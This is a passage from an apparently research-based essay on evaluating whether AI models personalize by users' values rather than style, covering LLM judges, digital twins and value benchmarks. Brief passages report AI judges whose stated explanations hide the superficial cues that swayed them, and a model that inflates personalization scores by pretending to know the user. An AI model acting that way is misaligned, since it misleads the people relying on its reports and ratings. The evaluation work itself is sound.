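The test data came from 26,000 users and 216,000 responses, including comments on news videos, book reviews, replies to Reddit posts and work emails. For most of the datasets, a language model wrote each user's profile from up to 20 earlier responses. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the final scoring in three steps:

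1. It picks out one to three key points in the real reply.
2. It rates how well the model's reply reflects each point, from 0 to 1, and averages these ratings to get the coverage C.
3. It subtracts a penalty P for irrelevant, unsupported or contradictory content.

The score is C − P, with a minimum of 0. If a model fully captures one of Ana's two points and half of the other, C is 0.75. If it also invents a sister who needs a lift, the judge might set P at 0.2, making the score 0.55.

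| Model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 9.5 |
| Trained to copy users' replies | 6.5 |
| Trained on scores for complete replies, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

The model trained to copy replies did worse than the model with no further training. Wu and colleagues report that the copying model imitated users' tone well but often took the opposite position, much like the style-copying model of Ana.

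However, its replies were also too long, and the judge's instructions penalise length, so some of the drop may be due to length rather than opinions. The separate ratings are also hard to explain if the model had learned style instead of values. On the Reddit data, copying lowered the rating for values from 36.2 to 23.1, but it also lowered the rating for communication, which covers tone and structure, from 16.2 to 7.9. Training may have made the replies worse in every respect, or the judge may have rated them lower on everything because they were bad overall, which would be a halo effect.

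HumanLM improved on the best alternative for each dataset by an average of 16.3%, with gains ranging from 4.3% on chatbot conversations to 36.0% on book reviews. But the scores it improved on were very low, and a score of 13.2 out of 100 means that most replies missed most of what the person said.

The results are less clear for values than overall. HumanLM was rated highest on values on three datasets, tied on one and came slightly behind another method on two. The judge also counts views that are narrower than lasting priorities as values. For example, it would count a reader's view that characters in a novel should feel real, which is of little use for predicting how that reader would treat a sick parent.

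### The participant study of HumanLM

Wu and colleagues also had 111 people compare the models' replies with their own. Participants answered questions about their values and how they communicate, then read a Reddit post about a personal dispute and wrote a reply of at least 40 words. They then saw replies from three models, in random order, and rated how similar each was to theirs. Because participants wrote first, the models' opinions could not influence what they wrote.

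For HumanLM, 55.9% of participants rated the reply "mostly similar" to their own or closer, compared with 45.0% for the best baseline, though another passage in the paper gives 68.6% for HumanLM. HumanLM received the highest similarity rating of the three models in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two.

These ratings are better evidence than the judge's scores, because each participant knew what they had meant to say. But the study left out the model trained to copy replies, so it can't show that people prefer a model that infers their values to one that copies their style. HumanLM also didn't have to infer the participants' values from old messages, because the participants had described them beforehand, including by ranking wealth, health, freedom and other priorities.

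Many of the disputes probably also have an answer that most people would give. In the paper's example post, two women hide their stepsister's passport so that she will miss a family holiday and babysit their children. Most readers will side with the stepsister, whatever their priorities. A model that gives typical answers could do well on this post, and the study did not test a model without the participant's profile.

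### Testing whether a reason leads to the action

Zhu and colleagues use a judge to choose between explanations of a person's action, such as ordering orange juice. Their method, Recon, gives a model only the situation and an explanation, and asks it what the person did. "I was thirsty" might lead the model to predict water, while "I like orange juice" leads it to the right drink. A judge compares the predictions with the real action, and Recon keeps the explanation that produced the closest prediction.

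The researchers tried this on eight people: two Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. They gave a model examples of each person's past remarks, with explanations added, and had it predict new remarks. Excluding ties, a judge found predictions based on Recon's explanations closer to the real remarks in 54.7% of comparisons with predictions based on explanations that hadn't been tested this way.

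The same judge had also helped choose the explanations, so it may have favored its own selections. With a judge from another company, the figure fell to 52.1%. This is a small advantage, but there is decent evidence that the explanations carry information about individuals. On the Supreme Court data, the win rate was 61.3% with the right justice's examples and explanations and 49.0% with the other justice's.

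Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can succeed without being the person's true reasoning. For example, "I can't stand the tap water here" could also lead a model to predict orange juice. Recon can reject explanations that fit the action badly, but it can't choose between two that fit equally well, such as Ana's concern for her parents and a fear of moving.

### How well judges agree with people

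Two human raters agreed with Recon's judge in 78% of the cases they checked, and with each other in 68%. Language models do much worse when they judge, without a reference text, whether personalization improved a response.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with facts from real users' conversations. Three hired raters first decided which facts were relevant to a request, and five language models then used those facts to write personalized responses. The raters judged 54.6% of these responses no better than a generic version. The LLM judges all gave higher ratings than the raters did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the raters' at only about 0.37.

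Part of the reason is that the raters often disagreed. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.325. If 0.37 is the best judge's correlation with the average of the three raters, we can estimate how high a perfect judge's correlation would be. The reliability of an average of k raters is roughly kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between individual raters. For these three raters it is 0.59. A perfect judge's correlation would be the square root of this, about 0.77, so the best judge reached roughly half the maximum.

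The raters had to guess what would help users they didn't know, and some of those users may have liked responses that the raters found pointless. If a chatbot planning Ana's week leaves Thursday free for her father's hospital visits, a hired rater might find this presumptuous, while Ana might be grateful. So the 54.6% is weak evidence about how often personalization helps users, but better evidence that language model judges can't replace human raters on this question.

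Using several judges won't necessarily solve the problem, because they can share the same mistakes. When models decided which facts were relevant, their average agreement with one another was 0.597, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human raters was 0.300. The models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, whereas each person marked about 20%. Wu and colleagues checked one of their datasets with a second judge and got the same ranking of methods. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the choice of judge, but both judges could still have made the same mistakes.

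A language model judge may mistakenly reward a response for mentioning the user. The response might begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and continue with the same advice anyone would get. Several judges gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, but human raters scored them almost the same either way. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own writing also tended to reward them most as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

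The correlation of 0.90 is suggestive rather than precise, because with only five models it means that the two rankings differ by one swap between neighbours. There were exceptions to the bias. GPT-5.4 was close to the human raters, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely mentioned such facts and marked down other models' responses that did. An evaluator should still avoid using the same model to write replies and to judge them.

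### How style affects a rating of values

A judge has to infer Ana's values from the text. In most of the writing that language models learn from, warm language probably accompanies caring about people. If a reply contains little other evidence, the judge may treat the warmth as evidence of benevolence. It may also treat any mention of her parents as evidence that the reply puts them first.

Asking the judge to explain its rating won't reliably reveal what influenced it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often changed their verdicts when researchers added superficial cues, such as information about a text's source, but didn't mention the cues in their explanations.

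A more direct check is to change one thing at a time. The evaluator first restyles a text while keeping its values fixed, then reverses its values while keeping its style fixed. Suppose Ana's boss asks her to work on Sunday. The judge rates each reply, in separate prompts, for how much it prioritises family over work, from 1 to 6. The ratings below are invented:

| Reply | Sound judge | Judge influenced by style |
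|---|---|---|
| Original: "Can't, Sunday's for my parents. Mum's roast waits for no spreadsheet." | 5 | 5 |
| Restyled: "I am unable to work on Sunday, as I have reserved the day for my parents." | 5 | 3 |
| Reversed: "Can do, my parents will cope. Mum's roast can wait for a spreadsheet." | 2 | 4 |

The sound judge's rating changes only when the priority changes. For the other judge, restyling lowers the rating by 2 points and reversing the priority lowers it by 1, so style affects the rating twice as much as the value it is supposed to measure does. The evaluator can run the same check on the judge's style ratings, which should fall for the formal reply and stay about the same for the reply with the reversed priority.

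*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes the restyling half of this check for judges of scientific ideas. When an idea is presented differently but its substance stays the same, the judge's score should barely change. A judge that gave every reply a 4 would pass this test, so a test of values also needs to reverse the value and see whether the score changes.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest adding one more version, in which Ana's assistant writes, "I know how much your parents mean to you, but you should work on Sunday." The judge shouldn't give this reply a high rating for putting family first just because it mentions her parents.

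### Making the restyled texts

Writing these versions by hand is slow, but language models that write them sometimes change more than the evaluator wants. *RATE* (2024) uses rewrites to study what reward models respond to. Its rewriting model sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes had become one about whether the user wanted the clothes "frustratingly square".

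As a precaution, the evaluator can have a model rewrite Ana's reply in formal prose and then rewrite the result in her style. The judge compares the two rewrites instead of comparing the formal version with her original. Both texts then contain traces of machine rewriting, so those traces are less likely to explain a difference in ratings.

People should also check that each restyled text still expresses the same value. A judge can help filter out obvious failures, but the choice of judge matters here too. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), four judges checked the same 100 rewrites, and the share that passed the style check ranged from 78% to 93%.

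Some changes of tone alter the values a text expresses. "No" and "I'm so sorry, I wish I could" are both refusals, but the second shows more concern for the other person, so a judge that rates it higher for benevolence may be right. The evaluator can have people who don't know the purpose of the test rate the same pairs, and count as error only the difference between how much the judge's ratings change with tone and how much theirs do.

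A few dozen texts would be a reasonable start. They should include formal texts rewritten in a jokey style, since a judge that scores any jokey text highly would otherwise look like one that recognises Ana. The judge should also rate some of her real messages, because a judge can score imitations above real writing, as in Sawant's blog experiment.

The same check could help to show whether Poole and Jahanbakhsh's trained adapters improved the advice itself or only its wording.

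### Cancelling a judge's bias with random preferences

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, designed a test in which the judge's bias averages out. To show how large the bias can be, they first told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, without telling it anything about the user. A judge's average rating for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. Giving the judge a user profile for comparison made the effect much smaller but didn't remove it.

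The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark uses simulated users with traits that affect how they write, such as enthusiasm. The researchers randomly choose what kind of response each trait makes a user prefer, so enthusiastic users want persuasive responses in one run and responses that avoid persuasion in another. To succeed, a model has to learn the connection from feedback during training and then recognise the trait in a new user's messages, because it can't rely on stereotypes about enthusiastic people.

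In the mathematics, a is a list of the user's traits, with 1 for a trait, −1 for its opposite and 0 if it doesn't apply. C is a table of random numbers that turns traits into preferences, p = Ca. J_j(y) is the judge's score for how strongly response y has property j, such as persuasiveness. The reward adds up these scores, weighted by the user's preferences:

r = Σ_j p_j · J_j(y)

Every number in C averages zero across runs, and C is independent of the users, their requests and any response written without their history. For a model that ignores the user's messages, the expected reward is therefore:

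E[r] = Σ_j Σ_i E[C_ji] · E[a_i · J_j(y)] = 0

Any bias of the judge is inside J_j(y), and the zero in front of it removes it from the average.

For example, suppose the judge always gives 3 points too many for persuasiveness, and a model that ignores the user gets 8. The reward is +8 in the half of the runs where the user wants persuasion and −8 in the half where the user dislikes it, so the average is 0. A model that has learned the user's preference might get 9 when the user wants persuasion and 4 when they don't, for an average of (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. The 3 extra points are in both scores, so they cancel here too.

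The method stops a biased judge from rewarding a model that has learned nothing about the user, but the judge still has to be able to recognise persuasion. If it gave every response the same score, all models would average 0, including the good ones.

Spohn and colleagues also scored responses in which the model only pretended to know the user, using a simplified version of this method that reverses a random half of the judge's scores. A model that ignores the user should therefore average 5.5. The ordinary responses averaged 5.52 and those with the pretense averaged 5.42, so pretending no longer raised the score.

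Some methods learned real preferences. The most successful used a classifier to choose a style instruction based on the user's messages. With Qwen-3.5-27B, it raised 1.79 users' scores for every one it lowered. The ratio rose to 2.88 when the researchers supplied the correct preference, so inferring preferences more accurately could improve the results considerably.

The simulated users' preferences are all about style, and a language model wrote their messages. The same method would be difficult to use with real values, because nobody can randomly assign Ana's priorities. An evaluator can use part of the method by having the judge rate each reply twice, once against Ana's value profile and once against a profile with her priorities reversed, and subtracting the second rating from the first. If the judge rates long or polished replies higher whatever values they reflect, this should raise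 both ratings by about the same amount, and the subtraction will mostly remove the effect.

Subtracting one rating from the other won't help if the judge treats Ana's warm tone as a sign that the reply puts family first. The tone would then raise the rating against her real profile and lower it against the reversed one, so the style-copying model would still get credit for values it hasn't learned. To detect this, the evaluator needs replies that have either the warm tone or the family priority, but not both.

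## Predicting answers and choices the model has not seen

An evaluator can avoid judging text by having the model choose from a fixed list of answers. Suppose Ana rates how likely she would be to take a better-paid job in another city, from 1 (certainly not) to 7 (certainly). The model has to predict her rating without having seen it. Because a number has no writing style, the style-copying model gets no credit for sounding like her, and scoring the prediction takes only simple arithmetic.

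Style in the record can still affect predictions indirectly. A model might infer from Ana's slang that she is about thirty, then answer as most thirty-year-olds would. The main remaining rival explanation for a correct prediction is that the model gave the typical answer for the person's group. This explanation is strong because most people give fairly ordinary answers to most questions.

A digital twin is a language model set up with one real person's data to answer as that person would. The large studies of digital twins mostly test attitudes, personality and behaviour in experiments, and only some of their questions are about values. But they are the best evidence on how much a personal record adds to a prediction based on typical answers.

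### Three scores

If the answers have no natural order, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the person's exact answer. For answers on a scale, researchers often give credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

A model can get a high accuracy score without telling people apart. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and a model guesses 4 for all of them. Its guesses are off by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, or 0.8 on average. The largest possible distance is 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6, or 0.87.

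Correlation across people measures whether the model predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. Here is the same model next to one that always guesses a point too high:

| Model | Predictions | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses 4 for everybody | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.87 | Undefined, so counted as 0 |
| Guesses one point too high | 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 0.83 | 1 |

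The second model has learned everything about how these people differ, yet its accuracy is lower. Correlation, however, ignores the constant error, which would matter to someone relying on the actual numbers, so an evaluator needs both accuracy and correlation.

The third score, normalised accuracy, is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people's first answers predict their own later answers to the same questions. This adjusts for people's inconsistency but not for easy questions. If the five people match their earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.90, guessing 4 for everybody gets a normalised accuracy of 0.96.

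It is more informative to calculate how much of the distance between a simple baseline and the retest the model covers:

share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

If the baseline is guessing 4 for everybody, the model that does exactly that now gets 0.

As with correlations, a good model can match a person's answers more often than the person's own answers match on a retest. Suppose somebody answers yes to a question 80% of the time and no 20% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

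### Twins built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), a personality questionnaire and several economic games, and repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts the answers.

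| Source of the prediction | Exact matches on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins have a normalised accuracy of about 0.92, which is their accuracy divided by the retest figure. Always choosing the most common answer scores 0.75 on the same measure. The best twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest figure, and the demographic twins closed about 5%.

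This is good evidence that the twins captured something individual. In a further check on 200 participants, the researchers compared the twins with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The best twins agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

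The twins' accuracy also didn't depend much on how people talked. When the researchers had a language model turn the interviews into bullet points that kept the facts but removed the participants' wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. An evaluator could do the same with Ana's messages. If the predictions barely change, they probably don't rely on her style.

Some of the accuracy came from finding answers in the interviews rather than working them out. The researchers compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to an interview question. Even so, the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a model could infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor, which is useful to know about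 the student but doesn't show what they value.

The economic games come closer to testing values because participants could earn real money. In one of them, the dictator game, a person has $5 and decides how much to give to a stranger. Across five such games, the twins with interviews and survey answers did not predict choices detectably better than the twins with only demographics. With choices put on a scale from 0 to 1, their average errors were 0.29 and 0.27, respectively. Guessing the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21.

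Five small decisions involving strangers are a narrow test, because someone who would give a stranger nothing might give up a great deal for their parents. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour under different incentives. If so, a twin could predict that Ana will say family comes first and still be poor at predicting when she will make sacrifices for her family.

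### Twin-2K-500 and a harder test

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original digital twins built from it had an accuracy of 71.7%, about 87.7% of the participants' retest accuracy, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

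That first test had no baseline of twins with only demographics. A team led by researchers at Columbia University added one and made the test harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the participants back for 19 new sub-studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered the outcomes and main measures in advance, so they couldn't choose them after seeing the results. They used GPT-4.1 for the main comparison:

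| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers about personality and preferences to 14 demographic facts changed accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. Correlation improved more clearly, so the extra answers did help the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 is still low. Squaring it suggests that the twins' predictions account for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. Inconsistent answers can't explain most of the shortfall, because a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.71 even if the reliability of people's answers were only 0.5.

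(The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. If one version tends to get higher answers, a model can predict some of the differences between people without knowing anything about them.)

An evaluator who looks only at accuracy can miss most of what the model has learned. For one outcome, a measure of how much people felt they lacked control, adding the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

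The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins were much more like typical members of a group than like the individuals they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by 0.132 on average from those of the demographic twins and by 0.252 from those of the people themselves.

The researchers tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation for any setup was 0.232. Newer models might do better, but Park and colleagues' result on economic games suggests that a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

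### Correlation within a person

Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, including 0.86 for their best twins on the five main personality traits. But they calculate the correlation separately for each person, across that person's scores, and then average the results, whereas Peng and colleagues calculate it separately for each outcome, across people.

To see why this makes a difference, suppose Ana and Ben answer three questions on a seven-point scale, and a model predicts the typical answer for both of them:

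| Question | Ana | Ben | Model's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is family important to you? | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Is money important to you? | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Is being famous important to you? | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Within each person, the correlation is 1, because the model's predictions rise and fall with the answers. Across people, it is undefined on every question, because the model makes the same prediction for Ana and Ben. The model can get a within-person correlation of 1 just by predicting that people care more about family than fame, as most do.

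Park and colleagues' demographic twins show the same pattern. Their within-person correlation for personality was 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as the error from guessing the average person's scores.

An evaluator with only one person to test can't calculate a correlation across people, but can still correct for typical answers. The evaluator subtracts the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then correlates what remains. Ana's answers become +1, 0 and −1, and the model's predictions all become 0, so the model gets no credit. The evaluator needs answers to the same questions from a reasonable number of other people, preferably people with Ana's background.

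Park and colleagues also report a measure that is normally calculated across people. On survey questions with ordered answers, the best twins had a correlation of 0.64 with participants, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. This measure estimates the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, so it tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. The gap between 0.64 and Peng and colleagues' 0.197 is probably too large for this difference alone to explain.

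### Why results differ so much

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) also report a favourable result in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions left out of the prompts. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation, measured across people for each question, was 0.590, about three times as high as in the Columbia-led study, which used the same measure.

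The difference is probably largely due to how closely the test questions resembled the record. The German twins answered questions from the same broad survey that supplied their data, which covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment. Many answers to such questions are related. For instance, someone's hours and job title help a lot in predicting their income. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new studies, many of them on subjects that the original questions barely covered, such as hiring algorithms or luxury goods.

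*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) also suggests that the relevance of information about a person matters more than its quantity. Models predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well from a small set of closely related information as from everything available. In the same paper, accuracies on 17 decision-making tasks from Twin-2K-500 were 68% to 72%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

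Ana's messages may be less informative than any of these surveys. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without any text, or more accurate than guesses drawn from the general population's scores. More posts didn't reliably help either. The models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, so a current one might answer more accurately from the same posts. But people rarely post a direct answer to a questionnaire item, whereas the interviewer in Park and colleagues' study could ask follow-up questions.

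The test is also harder when the model must predict answers people give later. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), models received Dutch people's answers from before 2023 and predicted their later ones. On the survey's recurring questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without personal data, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. More than half of the improvement came from the background facts.

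### Accurate averages without individual information

Many digital twin studies test whether twins reproduce the average result of an experiment. Reproducing that average is very weak evidence that a model has learned anything about a particular person.

Wang and colleagues examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each with two conditions. In the framing experiment, people saw the same choice described in terms of gains or losses. The description shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, which is a decent match. The researchers then subtracted the average for each condition, so that only differences between people in the same condition remained:

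ρ = correlation between (person's answer − people's average in that condition) and (twin's answer − twins' average in that condition)

For framing, ρ was 0.003. The twins reproduced the average effect but gave essentially no information about who would respond more strongly than others. The median ρ across the experiments was 0.028.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether twins could replace some of the participants in a study. At best, twins reduce the variance of an estimate by ρ². The highest ρ in any experiment was 0.260, which allows a reduction of at most 6.7%, and in that experiment the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

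These predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model. In a second test, on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, GPT-5.4 reached an average ρ of 0.222. That is better, perhaps partly because a person's party is directly relevant to the questions, but still a weak relationship.

### Choosing questions for the test

The test questions should be about the person's values but unlike anything in the record. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough. When Park and colleagues predicted a participant's view of sex before marriage, one version of the survey data still included their view of sex between teenagers. In a stricter version, Park and colleagues removed the whole survey section containing the question.

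If Ana's record shows that she refused jobs in Manchester and Bristol, asking whether she would take a job in Leeds is a poor test. A better question might be whether she would report a cousin who had made a false insurance claim. This still partly concerns family, but staying near home wouldn't protect her cousin, so a model can't answer by copying an earlier refusal. The evaluator should write all the options in the same neutral tone so that the model can't use style to choose between them.

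To find out whether the model can predict future decisions, the evaluator should end the record at a certain date and test only on later answers, as in the Dutch study. A random split could put a message explaining a decision in the record and the decision itself in the test.

Removing questions that are too easy also helps. *PRIME* (2025), which tests a personalization method on posts from Reddit's Change My View forum, first ran two small models ten times on each question without user history. It did this to keep questions that need personal information rather than common sense. Evaluators should do the same before testing the main model and report how many questions they removed, because scores on the remaining questions will be lower than in everyday use.

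### Baselines without personal data

The simplest baseline is the most common answer to each question. A stronger one is the same language model answering without any information about Ana, and another is the model given only her age, sex, education and similar facts. A model that has learned Ana's values should predict her answers better than all of these.

A conventional statistical model is also a useful baseline. Park and colleagues trained one, based on decision trees, on other participants' answers to the test questions. It used each person's demographics and other survey answers and reached 72.6%, nearly the same as the best prompted twins. Unlike the twins, it needed other people's answers to the same questions. But its result shows that a program can predict individuals about as well without understanding the questions, by finding which answers tend to go together.

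If developers trained a model to use records, removing the record only at test time gives an unfair baseline, because the model has learned to rely on it and may do worse than a model that never had it. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* with a small model that sorted news articles into 15 categories, using earlier articles from the same user's record. The record seemed to add 4.8 points when they removed it only for the test, but 2.3 points when they compared against a model trained without records.

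### The wrong-person control

In a wrong-person control, the evaluator gives the model somebody else's record and checks whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, the model probably wasn't using anything specific to the person.

A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because another person's record usually differs in subject matter as well as in values. Romanova and colleagues tested several replacements:

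| Record given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, using a model trained without records | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's record with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. Most of this fall came from the wrong record misleading the model, since the random record was also 7.9 points worse than no record, so the fall is weaker evidence of personalization than its size suggests. Nearly all of it disappeared when the replacement record contained other users' articles on the same subjects. Records with only the category labels, and no text, reproduced 86% of the original gap between the user's own record and a random one.

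A person's own record also helped more when that person was in the training data. For those users, it added 3.2 points over a similar user's record, but for new users it added only 0.65 (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). The model may partly have learned to identify particular people and reproduce their usual answers, so evaluators should test on people who were not in the training data.

Sorting news articles isn't much like predicting moral choices, so these numbers won't apply there, but the problem with random swaps very likely will. If Ana often writes about her parents and a random stranger writes about football, the swap changes the topic, the style and the values at once.

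Other studies have used closer replacements. *Less Is Personal* replaces individual items in a record with items from other users that match in content, and leaves out any item with fewer than three close enough matches. *PRIME* replaces the whole profile with profiles from users who vary in similarity to the original user, and all its scores fell even with the most similar user's profile.

For a test of values, though, the evaluator needs someone like Ben, who has Ana's background and sense of humour but different priorities. Ideally, he would also write about his parents as often as she does. The person most similar to Ana may share her priorities too, and then the model could do just as well with that person's record even if it had learned her values.

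The evaluator can then check whether the predictions follow the record. Suppose Ana and Ben gave different answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. The model predicts the answers once with Ana's record and once with Ben's, and the evaluator scores each set against the person whose record it was. The results below are invented:

| Model | Matches Ana, given her record | Matches Ben, given his record | Average |
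|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the record | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 50% |
| Uses the record | 30 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 70% |

A model that gives the same answers for both Ana and Ben must average exactly 50%, because every answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Giving typical answers therefore can't raise the average. One pair of people could be unusual, so the evaluator should repeat the test with many pairs.

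### Separate results for unusual people

If 80 of 100 people would turn down a job to stay near their parents, a model that predicts that everyone will refuse is right 80% of the time but wrong about the other 20 people.

Several twin studies found problems of this kind. Jia and colleagues' twins were most accurate for people with common patterns of answers and least accurate for those with rare ones. Di Cursi and colleagues' models did better for people near the middle of a personality trait than for those at the extremes. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the way errors varied with people's actual answers suggests that the twins guessed too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high ones. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views, more education, or higher incomes.

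An evaluator can report accuracy separately for the questions on which a person's answer differs from the most common answer in their group. A baseline that always predicts the most common answer scores 0 on these questions, so a model that gets any of them right cannot be relying only on that answer. But a model that always predicted unusual answers would do well on them, so the evaluator also needs to report accuracy on the remaining questions.

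Some unusual answers will be slips. If Ana accidentally ticks "agree" instead of "disagree", we shouldn't expect a model to predict it. To remove most of these slips, researchers can ask her the same questions again a few weeks later and keep only the unusual answers she repeats.

### Separate results for value conflicts

Questions that set two of a person's values against each other should also be scored separately, because they are usually a small part of a general survey. If 20 of a test's 200 questions involve such a conflict, a model that gets 160 of the 180 ordinary questions and 8 of the 20 conflict questions right is 84% accurate overall, but only 40% accurate on the questions that reveal the person's priorities.

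The evaluator should mark the conflict questions before running the model, and have people who haven't seen the predictions check that each question involves two values the person holds. The insurance question is a conflict for Ana only if she cares about honesty as well as about her cousin.

Twenty questions are too few for a precise result. If the model gets 8 of them right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from roughly 20% to 64%. Testing 50 people would give 1,000 answers, but answers from the same person are related. The evaluator should therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling people rather than individual answers. A more precise result for Ana alone requires asking her more questions.

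Where possible, some of the conflicts should be decisions with real consequences. Park and colleagues' twins improved greatly on survey questions but not at all on the economic games, so success in predicting what people say about their priorities is weak evidence that a model can predict what they will do. An evaluator could record the model's predictions about Ana's next few months, such as whether she will work on a bank holiday for double pay, then compare them with what she does.

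## Testing with choices that set values against style

A model can predict most of Ana's answers from things that usually accompany her values, such as her style. Crossed choices, which set her values against her style, can show whether the model is doing this. Her record may contain only a few, so an evaluator may have to write more.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine language models this way, using imaginary users whose values they chose. The eleven values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and not harming others, and five of Schwartz's values, such as tradition and benevolence. GPT-4o proposed surface features, and the researchers kept 20 pairs that human raters found shallow, fairly balanced in appeal and widely applicable. In one pair, an AI tool gives feedback either often or only when necessary.

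One imaginary user is choosing between AI tools for a law firm. The test works like this:

1. The researchers pair each value with a surface feature. This user prefers tools that avoid harm and give frequent feedback to tools that correct past errors and give little feedback.
2. A language model writes realistic choices between two such tools, without naming the values.
3. The model under test reads up to 40 of these choices. In every one, the user picks the tool that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback.
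4. The model then predicts a crossed choice, between a tool that avoids harm but gives little feedback and one that corrects past errors and gives frequent feedback.

The model has followed the value if it predicts the first tool, and the surface feature if it predicts the second. Each model was asked 12,000 questions, with ten crossed choices at each of three record lengths for each of 400 combinations of values, features and settings. The analysis covers 104,725 usable answers.

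The models followed the value in only 30% of the choices that set values against style. In follow-up experiments on a smaller sample of 1,302 questions, the researchers asked the models to reason first, or told them to put the user's underlying values ahead of shallow preferences.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
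| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| All models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

More examples didn't raise the rate, which was 31% with the shortest records and 30% with the longer ones. Larger models didn't do better either. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often.

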